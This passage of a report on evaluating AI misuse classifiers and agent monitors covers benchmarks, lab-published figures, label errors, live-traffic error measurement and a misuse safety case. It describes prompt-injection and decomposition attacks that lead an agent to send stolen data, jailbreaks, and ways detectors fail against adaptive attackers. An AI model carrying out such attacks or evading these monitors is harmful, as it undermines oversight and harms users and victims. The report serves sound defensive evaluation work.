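The ranking also depends on the scoring formula. Half of the BELLS score comes from avoiding false positives, and a quarter comes from each of the two detection rates. A program would score 0.5 whether it flagged everything or nothing. A high score also does not mean a system is ready for use. In the 10-million example, GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 150,000 false flags a day.

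The tests date from January and February 2025, and every general model in the table has since had successors. The ranking is probably more outdated than the broader finding that a detector must be built on a capable language model to interpret text correctly. Specialised training may still help. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models with such training, but Mariaccia and colleagues could not test them because they had no access.

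BELLS also shows that testing how a model classifies prompts is no substitute for testing how it responds to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses contradicted its own classifications on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's did so on more than half. The models answered prompts they had classified as harmful or refused prompts they had classified as harmless.

### Flagging harm at the right moment

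An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job, so a monitor also has to react at the right time. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts that covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. For the decomposition attacks, Google's open model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and made up the results of its tool calls, so the agent never touched a real system.

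The researchers marked a harm window in the harmful transcripts. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent takes the step that completes the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the user wants to steal a company's financial data. The agent drafts a deceptive email to employees at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is too early, because an unsent draft has hurt nobody, and a flag at message 71 is too late. The median window was ten messages long for split-up jobs and two for injections.

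Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models with different instructions and different views of the transcript. These are four results for split-up jobs, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor does | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
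| Reads the conversation and judges the intent behind the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts relevant passages, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four. AUC and recall don't depend on where a flag occurs, so a flag at message 1 counts as much as one at message 25. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A monitor that checks for intent can detect a plan before the agent has done anything harmful, which helps it tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones but makes its timing worse.

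Some of the failure comes from the strictness of the measure. The intent monitor often flagged the user's message just before the window opened, and after allowing for these early flags, it did about as well as the monitor that judges actions. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the researchers chose each threshold using the test transcripts. When they used separate transcripts to choose it, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 points on average.

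Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the company does with it. A flag that stops the agent may interrupt innocent work, but one that only triggers closer monitoring may be a useful warning.

Pramod and colleagues made versions of their harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, but a team investigating the user would want to know about the request. Their false-positive rate is therefore relevant to deciding whether to stop an agent, but much less relevant to reviewing an account.

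Performance on one kind of misuse was also a poor predictor of performance on the other. On prompt injections, the intent monitor had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while the monitor that judges actions reached 0.985.

### Rare attacks, unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

To study what the usual test conditions don't reveal about detectors of hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that included both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the eleven reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

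The paper's own experiments used several detectors trained on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, with each threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. One of these was the detector for which only 7.6% of alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked. That figure depends on which legitimate sessions are in the test as well as on how rare attacks are. It would be 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

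Next, the researchers tested detectors on unfamiliar tools, meaning programs such as email clients and payment services that the agent can use but that were missing from the detector's training data. A detector that used the sequence of tools had an AUC of 0.936, and a simpler one that used only general features such as session length had 0.830. The researchers then hid more and more of the tool names. The detectors' rankings began to reverse when about half the tools were unfamiliar. With every name hidden, the sequence detector fell to 0.674, while the simpler one stayed at 0.830.

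The sequence detector saw no unknown tools in training, so it scored innocent sessions with such tools far too high. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely solved the problem. Without that fix, a company choosing the detector with the better test result would have ended up with the one that performed worse when customers connected new tools.

Performance fell even further when the detectors were tested on a different benchmark. Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached AUCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when retrained on AgentDojo. They could therefore learn the second benchmark, but what they had learned from the first did not help.

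A near-perfect result may only mean that the detector has learned how somebody generated the data. One detector that used the full text of each session scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift, each type of session came from its own template, and the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so just searching for these phrases gave an AUC of 0.998.

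One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck prompt, worked on both benchmarks. It has a language model judge whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request. It scored 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, although Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the score. Most of its alerts could still be false. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 9.6% of alerts would be correct with Llama 3.3 as the underlying model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be correct on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

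These experiments used one pair of benchmarks, and AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other detectors. But a company can easily test for these failures before it trusts a vendor's result.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for the classifiers that guard their own models. Some come from real traffic and some from tests.

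| System | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5% | Automated test |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Refusals rose by 0.38% | Real traffic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | No attack got full answers to all eight target questions | More than 1,700 hours of attempts by testers |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | 0.05% of queries refused | Real traffic, in shadow deployment |
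| OpenAI's topic classifier (2025) | Recall 96%, precision 74% | Test resembling real traffic |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitor (2025) | Recall 84%, precision 65% | Test of difficult cases |

The figures for the first system come from Anthropic, as cited in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. In that system, one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that both learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of categories of harmful and permitted content. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the categories and generate new examples.

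Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent 1,700 hours attacking the second system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer eight dangerous questions in about as much detail as it would without safeguards. This is good evidence that such a method is hard to find, but 1,700 hours is only about a year's work for one person. An attacker who needs the answer to one question also does not need a method that works on all eight.

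OpenAI's figures come from its *ChatGPT Agent* system card (2025), which describes a two-stage biology monitor like the later one for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on prompts and replies that represented real traffic. The labels were synthetic, which presumably means that a model assigned them. The classifier's precision of 74% is the share of flagged content that was about biology, so it doesn't measure how many users were dangerous.

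OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on harder examples. These were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases of research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Biology experts labelled them by hand. Because the examples were hard, the monitor's recall on ordinary dangerous requests could well be higher than 84%. However, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, points out that sophisticated users may get past the safeguards more often than these test sets suggest.

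The reasoning monitor's precision of 65% is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not report alongside it what share of the test cases were dangerous. If half were dangerous, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the acceptable cases; if a tenth were, it wrongly flagged about 5%. Multiplying the two recalls would not give the recall of the whole system, because OpenAI measured them on different cases and with different definitions of a correct flag.

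None of these figures measures recall on real traffic. A company can count refusals without knowing which were right, but to measure recall it has to find the abuse its classifier missed, which takes an audit after launch.

### Disputed labels and AI judges

A test is only as good as its labels, and people often disagree about what counts as abuse. BELLS includes harmful requests for expert advice as one of its 11 categories. GPT-4 caught 30% of these and DeepSeek V3 only 3%, although both caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both models could almost certainly understand the requests for advice, so their low scores probably reflect a different definition of harm from the one BELLS uses.

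The BELLS score leaves out the borderline prompts, such as one asking where to find a free copy of Adobe Photoshop. This makes the score less ambiguous, but a company still has to decide how to handle such requests. If the company's policy differs from the benchmark's, some of the measured errors are not errors under that policy.

Using AI judges to label cases saves time and spares people from reading disturbing material, but it also introduces errors that can be hard to see. Suppose a test contains 100 abusive conversations and the classifier catches 80. If an AI judge recognises 85% of the abuse in both the catches and the misses, it labels 68 of the 80 catches and 17 of the 20 misses as abusive. The measured recall is 68 out of 85, or 80%, which is correct. But if the judge tends to miss the same kinds of abuse as the classifier, it might recognise all 80 catches and only 5 of the misses.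 The measured recall is then 80 out of 85, or 94%.

This problem is much worse when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are abusive, and the judge finds them all but also mislabels 0.1% of the legitimate ones. About 1,000 of its 1,100 "abusive" labels are then wrong. Measured against those labels, a classifier with a true recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a recall of only about 10% if its errors were independent of the judge's. If it flagged all the legitimate conversations that the judge mislabelled, its recall would appear to be almost 100%.

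Pramod and colleagues checked some of their AI-made labels, in which Claude Opus 5 had marked where the harm began in the split-up jobs. Run again on 40 transcripts, the same model chose the same message in 37. This shows consistency but doesn't establish that the labels are correct, since the model could make the same mistake both times. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company, chose the same message in only 27. The two models mostly disagreed about whether an action was harmful at all. Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts of split-up jobs, and the researchers left those out of the timing results.

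A model can also score higher on a test that a similar model generated. A Llama model generated AgentDrift, and Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on both Llama and Claude. Relative to Claude's, Llama's AUC was 0.043 higher on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo. The researchers suggest that familiarity helped, though the two models also differ in ability.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) note in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, that an LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers and that attackers can manipulate the judge. The usual check is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. For abuse detection, the sample should include cases on which the judge and the classifier agree, because people who review only the disagreements will miss the mistakes that the two share.

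### Languages, changing traffic and opponents who adapt

BELLS breaks its results down by type of harm and style of disguise but not by language. An average can hide large differences between languages. If a classifier had a false-positive rate of 1% for 95% of users and 10% for the remaining 5%, who write in another language, the overall rate would be 1.45%. That is close to the majority's rate, but the minority would receive about a third of all false flags. Translating an English test helps only partly, since people in another country may use different slang and commit different kinds of fraud. A company needs labelled cases from each language in which it plans to let the classifier act.

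Traffic also changes after a test ends, as customers connect new tools, the company releases new models, and people find new uses for them. Abbasi and colleagues tried to correct their thresholds for unfamiliar fields by using 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the original alert rate. This lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still far too high for most purposes. Another detector's recall fell to 12–27%. Counting alerts takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the right sessions trigger them.

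The most serious gap is that a fixed test set doesn't show how abusers will adapt to the classifier. In the attacked sessions, Abbasi and colleagues changed one superficial feature that an attacker could control, and one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agent. Only one of the eleven evaluations in their audit considered attackers who adapt. Pramod and colleagues write that good results on their own benchmark provide no information about robustness against a deliberate adversary.

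An average over known attacks can be misleading even if every label is correct. A classifier that always catches 19 methods of attack and always misses a twentieth has 95% recall on a test with equal numbers of each, but an attacker who discovers the twentieth method will succeed every time. A second classifier that has a 95% chance of catching any attempt, whatever the method, has the same recall on the test. An attacker who tries ten times against it has a 40% chance of getting through at least once, but will almost certainly be flagged several times. Only the second classifier gives a company that reviews whole accounts a good chance of noticing the attacker.

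## Measuring errors on live traffic

Once a classifier is running, a company can check the classifier's decisions on real users instead of relying on a test set. Checking flagged cases is fairly easy, but finding the abuse that the classifier missed is much harder.

### Precision from a sample of flags

To estimate precision, a company has people check a random sample of flags and decide which are correct. In the example of 10 million conversations a day, the two-stage system raised about 5,900 flags, of which 882 were correct. If reviewers check 400 random flags and find 60 abusive conversations, they estimate precision at 15%, with a 95% range of about 11.5% to 18.5%. At five minutes a flag, the review takes about 33 hours. A service with ten times as many flags could use a sample of the same size, because the width of the range depends almost entirely on how many flags the reviewers check.

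Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses this method. Its *Precision* (2025) describes labelling samples of the content the company has acted against and reporting the result with a 95% range. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one in eleven of Facebook's actions was a mistake. These figures count decisions by both software and people.

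An overall precision figure can hide a bad classifier if one type of abuse makes up most of the cases. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so it measures precision separately for each. Suppose a platform removes 100 million pieces of spam with 99% precision and 5 million violent posts with 80% precision. It wrongly removes a million of each. Overall precision is 98.1%, and applying that figure to the violent posts would give an estimate of only about 95,000 mistakes.

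A company can also make the same mistakes look much rarer by reporting them as a share of all content instead of a share of removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted for breaking its rules. The trade news site Social Media Today gives the precision of Meta's removals as 90%. At that precision, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts, even though 10% of the posts it removed had broken no rules.

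### Why recall is harder to measure

The missed cases are scattered among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of these at random and find no abuse. The rule of three, which gave the 3/n limit on false alarms in tests, also applies to misses. If a share p of the unflagged conversations is abusive, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Here that limit is 0.03%, so the system could have missed up to 3,000 abusive conversations. Recall could be anywhere from 882/(882 + 3,000), or 23%, to 100%.

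In this example, the system actually misses 118 conversations, so its recall is 88%. A random sample of 10,000 has an 89% chance of containing none of them, so the company would spend more than 800 hours reading and get this uninformative result on about eight days out of nine. Finding one abusive conversation wouldn't help much either. The estimate would be 1,000 misses, with a 95% range from about 25 to 5,600, which corresponds to recall between 14% and 97%.

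To show that recall was at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 136,000 unflagged conversations without finding any abuse. That would take more than 11,000 hours. Even if true recall were 88%, they would have only about a one in five chance of finding none.

Sampling works better for common violations. Meta estimates that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 instances. In the example of 10 million conversations, abuse is far rarer, and the system has already flagged most of it.

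### Ways to narrow the range

Misses are most likely among conversations that scored just below the threshold, so reviewers can look there. Suppose they read half of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and find 40 abusive ones. The 10,000 then probably include about 80, so recall is unlikely to be much above 882/(882 + 80), or 92%.

Sampling by score is much less useful for showing that recall is high. If the reviewers read another 5,000 of the remaining 9.99 million conversations and find no abuse, those 9.99 million could still contain about 6,000 misses. The lower end of the range for recall is then about 13%, which is worse than the 23% from a purely random sample of the same total size. The company can rule out those 6,000 misses only by assuming that conversations with low scores are safe. A new kind of attack that the classifier scores like ordinary chat would make that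 assumption false.

Staff can also write abusive conversations themselves and add them to live traffic as test cases. If the system flags 170 of 200, its recall on these cases is 85%, with an uncertainty range of about 80% to 90%. But the test covers only the kinds of abuse staff thought of. If their cases resemble 70% of real abuse and the system catches just 20% of the rest, its true recall is about 66%. The test accounts may also lack the long history that the system uses to judge real ones.

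User reports provide a check that doesn't depend on the company anticipating each kind of abuse. If reviewers confirm 50 abusive conversations from reports and the system had already flagged 35 of them, estimated recall is 70%, with a range of about 56% to 81%. This estimate is unbiased only if the system is as likely to catch reported abuse as unreported abuse. The victim of a scam on a social network can report it, but when someone privately asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, there is usually nobody else who sees the conversation and could report it.

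Tips from the police, journalists or other companies can uncover some of this private abuse. However, outsiders often hear of a case because the company failed to stop it, so recall among these cases is probably lower than recall overall. There may also be too few tips to estimate recall well for any one type of abuse.

People have to check reports before counting them. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists about 654,000 user notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025. About 19% led Meta to remove the content or restrict access to it. For trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators in the EU recognise for their expertise in illegal content, the share was 79% of 401 notices. That figure excludes another 339 trusted flagger notices that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action. If they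 all concerned Facebook, the share would be 43%.

Reports are also useless as a measure of recall if nobody processes them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form for EU users. The test was small and run by a critic of the company, but it suggests that a low number of reports is weak evidence of few misses.

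The 92% ceiling from score sampling, the 85% from seeded cases and the 70% from user reports describe different kinds of abuse, so they do not contradict one another. Averaging them would give a number with no clear meaning.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers sometimes label a case wrongly. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let q be the share of a sample that reviewers label abusive, R the share of abusive cases they recognise, and F the share of legitimate cases they wrongly label abusive. Then

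true share = (q − F) / (R − F)

Suppose reviewers label 71 of 400 flags abusive, or 17.75%. If they recognise 90% of abusive cases (R) and mislabel 5% of legitimate ones as abusive (F), the corrected precision is (0.1775 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 15%. The company needs to measure R and F on similar cases that more careful reviewers have already labelled.

The correction is much less useful for finding rare misses. If reviewers mislabel 0.1% of legitimate conversations, they will label about ten in a sample of 10,000 as abusive even when none are. With F set at 0.1%, the formula correctly gives zero. But if the company wrongly believes F is 0.05%, the formula gives a share of 0.056%, or about 5,600 misses in 10 million conversations. Few companies could measure F precisely enough to avoid this error.

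A better approach is to review those ten conversations again, more carefully. Meta sometimes has two people label the same sample and a third settle any disagreement. This should catch careless mistakes, but it won't help if all three misread the rule in the same way.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals for four half-year periods, beginning with *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages below are calculated from its rounded figures.

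| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

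Neither percentage for 2026 is the share of bans that were wrongful. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, who may differ from other banned users. The 0.37% treats all 11 million bans without an appeal as correct, but some of those users may have been innocent and missed the notice, expected to lose, or moved to another chatbot.

The missing number is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, the total would depend on that share as follows:

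| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The last row uses the appeal rate for all banned users, so treating 10.6% as the error rate assumes that innocent and guilty users are equally likely to appeal. Innocent users probably appeal more often, which would make the true rate lower. But it could also be higher, because a fraudster loses nothing by appealing every ban, while an innocent user who tried Claude once may not bother.

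Anthropic's decisions on appeals can also be wrong. If its reviewers recognised only half of the wrongful bans they reviewed, and wrongly reinstated nobody, all the totals in the table would double. An overturned ban doesn't always mean the ban was a mistake, since a company may decide to give someone a second chance.

Facebook's figures show how far apart the two percentages can be. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 1.58 million posts in the EU under its cybersecurity rules and received about 41,000 complaints about such removals. It restored about 39,000 posts after complaints, which is 94% of the complaints but only 2.5% of the removals. (Meta notes that some complaints concern removals from earlier periods, so these shares are approximate.)

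The increase in Anthropic's overturned bans is also hard to interpret. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic could have made more mistakes, become more willing to reverse them, or banned people for different reasons. In the first two periods, the text beside the figures mentions only the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may use Claude for. Anthropic's January 2026 edition adds the terms of service and the policy on supported countries. The 2026 figures have the same wider description, so the change in wording cannot explain the eightfold rise.

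The figures have no breakdown by reason. If many of the new bans concern location, a large share of the reversals may involve travellers or people using a VPN, which hides a user's location. The reversals would then be a poor measure of how well Anthropic detects fraud or malware.

Anthropic could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If reviewers checked 1,000 and found 20 wrongful ones, the estimated rate of wrongful bans in that group would be 2%, with a range of about 1% to 3%. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 170 hours. None of the four editions gives a rate of wrongful bans among those not appealed.

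### Error rates published under EU law

According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Companies first used the EU's common reporting template for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the results that eight large platforms reported about themselves. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that were correct. The last column is calculated from the other three.

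| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
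| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The calculation works because every wrong decision is either a miss or a false alarm. If all three figures describe the same cases, then

share of cases that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

The results suggest that the platforms measured very different things. YouTube's figures fit a pool of cases in which about 1% broke the rules, while TikTok's fit a pool in which nearly all did. For Snapchat, the calculated share is above 100%, so its three figures must come from different sets of decisions or from incompatible averages.

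Social Media Today reports that TikTok said automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". These figures match TikTok's recall and precision in the table, so its "recall" seems to be the share of known violations that software handled alone. If so, a violation that nobody found would not count as a miss.

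YouTube's recall of 0.15% is just as hard to take literally. It may count violations handled by people as ones the software missed, but this is a guess. Accuracy is not very informative when abuse is uncommon, because software that never flagged anything would also be about 98.9% accurate on YouTube's cases.

Changing definitions can also disrupt comparisons within a single company. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and its figure for the second half was 91.8%. A change in definition is a more likely explanation for the drop than a tenfold rise in the error rate.

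For the first half of 2025, Meta used another measure, the automation overturn rate, which is the share of automated removals that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate is lower than the rate for any language, so it must cover other material too. Meta warns that it restores some posts that were not removed by mistake, and that it does not restore every post that was.

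A low overturn rate can also mean that few people complained or that nobody could judge their complaints. The rate for Irish was 6.3%, yet Meta listed no reviewers for Irish. Meta's sampled precision is probably a better guide to wrongful removals because it doesn't depend on complaints.

The AI companies report less about errors on live traffic. In its report for 2024, OpenAI gives no live error rate under "Indicators of accuracy". It cites an internal test in which a new moderation model improved by 42% on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. It also says people periodically check its systems' outputs, but it doesn't give the results.

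OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate data templates and warns that figures may not be comparable between services or periods. In those templates, OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service, so the total would overstate how many people lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also refers readers to templates for the numbers. It covers only some features of Claude.ai, so an error rate from it would not describe the whole service.

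The EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules for that category, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Those rules require services to publish their moderation data twice a year.

Even the counts of actions behind these error rates can be unreliable. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms. Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 of them in the EU's public database, which should contain them all. The published error rates are therefore not a sound basis for ranking companies. They could be used to track one company's progress over time, as long as it stated its definitions and kept them the same.

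### Monitoring for drift

A classifier that works well at launch may get worse as users and attackers change, a problem engineers call drift. Meta first runs a new tool in a shadow deployment, where reviewers check what it would have done to current content. After launch, Meta monitors how often the tool acts, how many users appeal and how many win. If these numbers look abnormal, Meta may send a sample of recent decisions to reviewers or withdraw the tool.

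Appeals can warn of errors with little extra work, but they arrive late and come only from people who complain. A weekly random sample of flags avoids both problems. Suppose reviewers check 100 flags a week and precision is normally 15%. They should find between 8 and 22 correct flags in most weeks. If precision fell to 10%, they would find about 10, which is still within that range. Over four weeks, they would find about 40 correct flags instead of the expected 60, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. A company that needs to notice a drop sooner has to review more flags each week.

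Drift in recall is harder to spot. If the number of correct flags falls by half, abuse may have become rarer, or abusers may have found a way around the classifier. Seeded cases can reveal that the system no longer recognises familiar attacks, for example after a faulty software update. But staff can't seed a kind of attack they don't know about, so the first sign of one may be a user report or an outside tip.

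Reviewers' standards can also change over time. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that its measured prevalence of nudity, bullying and graphic violence rose largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. By contrast, Meta attributes a later rise of 0.05 percentage points in violent content on both Facebook and Instagram to events in the world. A company can separate the two causes by mixing some old cases into each new sample without telling the reviewers. If they label more of the old cases abusive than they did before, their standards have changed.

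## From test results to permission to act without review

Before letting a classifier act without review, a developer has to measure the classifier's error rate and show that the test conditions were realistic and the remaining errors are tolerable. For serious misuse, the developer can set out that argument in a safety case.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI misuse. A developer can argue that its model can't help with serious harm. If it can, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep people from using that capability.

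In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, work through the argument for an imagined chatbot that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little expertise and less than $30,000. The company guards against misuse with refusal training, classifiers on messages and replies, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and daily updates. The company has to show that the expected harm added by the chatbot is below a fixed limit, which could be set in deaths per year.

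The company starts by measuring how much work it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. A red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get useful answers. Each answer gets a grade from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
3. The company plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
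4. It adds time for bans. Testers keep their accounts, because constant bans would interrupt their search, but they take a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

This estimates the attacker's effort instead of the detector's recall. Testers can also change their methods when one fails, which a fixed test set doesn't allow.

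An "uplift model" then estimates risk from the effort needed to evade the safeguards. It treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice needs t days to make r requests to an unprotected chatbot, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) days, the novice needs t + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. Expected harm is the number of attempts a year, times the harm done by a success, times the average chance of success given how long people are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected chatbot minus the expected harm with no chatbot.

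As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and those who finish the work have a 1% chance of success.

| | Days of work needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 180 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Chatbot with safeguards that add 60 days | 90 | 10% | 0.10 |

The protected chatbot adds 0.08 successes a year, or about one every 12 years. The company then compares this figure, multiplied by the harm of a success, with its limit. (In the paper, the formula for the risk with no chatbot contains the success curve for the unprotected chatbot, apparently by mistake.)

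### The assumption that matters most

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and concede that some are false, though they think a developer can make them all conservative. For example, the model assumes that the chatbot affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that novices would send a protected chatbot the same requests in the same order.

The paper doesn't rank its assumptions, but the argument probably depends most on the red team finding ways past the safeguards at least as quickly as real attackers would. Suppose novices could buy a working jailbreak, so that evasion took 10 days instead of 60, and 35% of them would persist for the 40 days they now needed. Expected successes would rise to 0.35 a year and the uplift to 0.33, about four times the original estimate. The company could still launch if its limit were 0.5 extra successes a year,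 but with a limit of 0.1 the decision would depend entirely on the evasion time.

The paper's hypothetical company therefore hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, and makes sure they hold no shares in it. It also gives them at least as much information about the system as a novice would have. But a small team is competing with everyone who tries the chatbot after launch, so testing continues. Testers may also search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market.

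Much of the remaining evidence is expert judgement about questions such as whether the requests are representative and whether the model's inputs are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would itself produce false warnings. An estimate like this is most useful when all plausible inputs lead to the same decision.

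### What would reopen the decision

In the example, the company promises to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that risk will exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit because novices still needed time to finish their projects.

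The paper calls its one-month period arbitrary and leaves open how to handle harm that takes only a few days, for which a month would be far too long. A jailbreak for writing scam messages could hurt people the same afternoon it is shared, so a company could not rely on a slow response.

A new jailbreak is one reason to reopen a case. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also mentions new routes to harm and steps outside the chatbot becoming easier. Another reason is that models become more capable. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results, the company could no longer rule out the highest level of cyber risk for its upcoming model Astra.

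A safety case of this kind has a large gap because it covers only missed abuse. A classifier that blocked every message would easily pass. Before letting software act against users, a company also needs evidence about the legitimate users the software would affect.

### Four stages of permission

A company can collect that evidence gradually, by letting a classifier do a little more each time its results justify it.

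The classifier first runs silently, as a shadow deployment. This requires test results good enough to justify the computing, and a rule on how long to keep the records. Staff then sample the flags to measure precision for each language and type of customer. If nobody checks the samples, the company should switch the classifier off, because it is scanning private conversations for no purpose.

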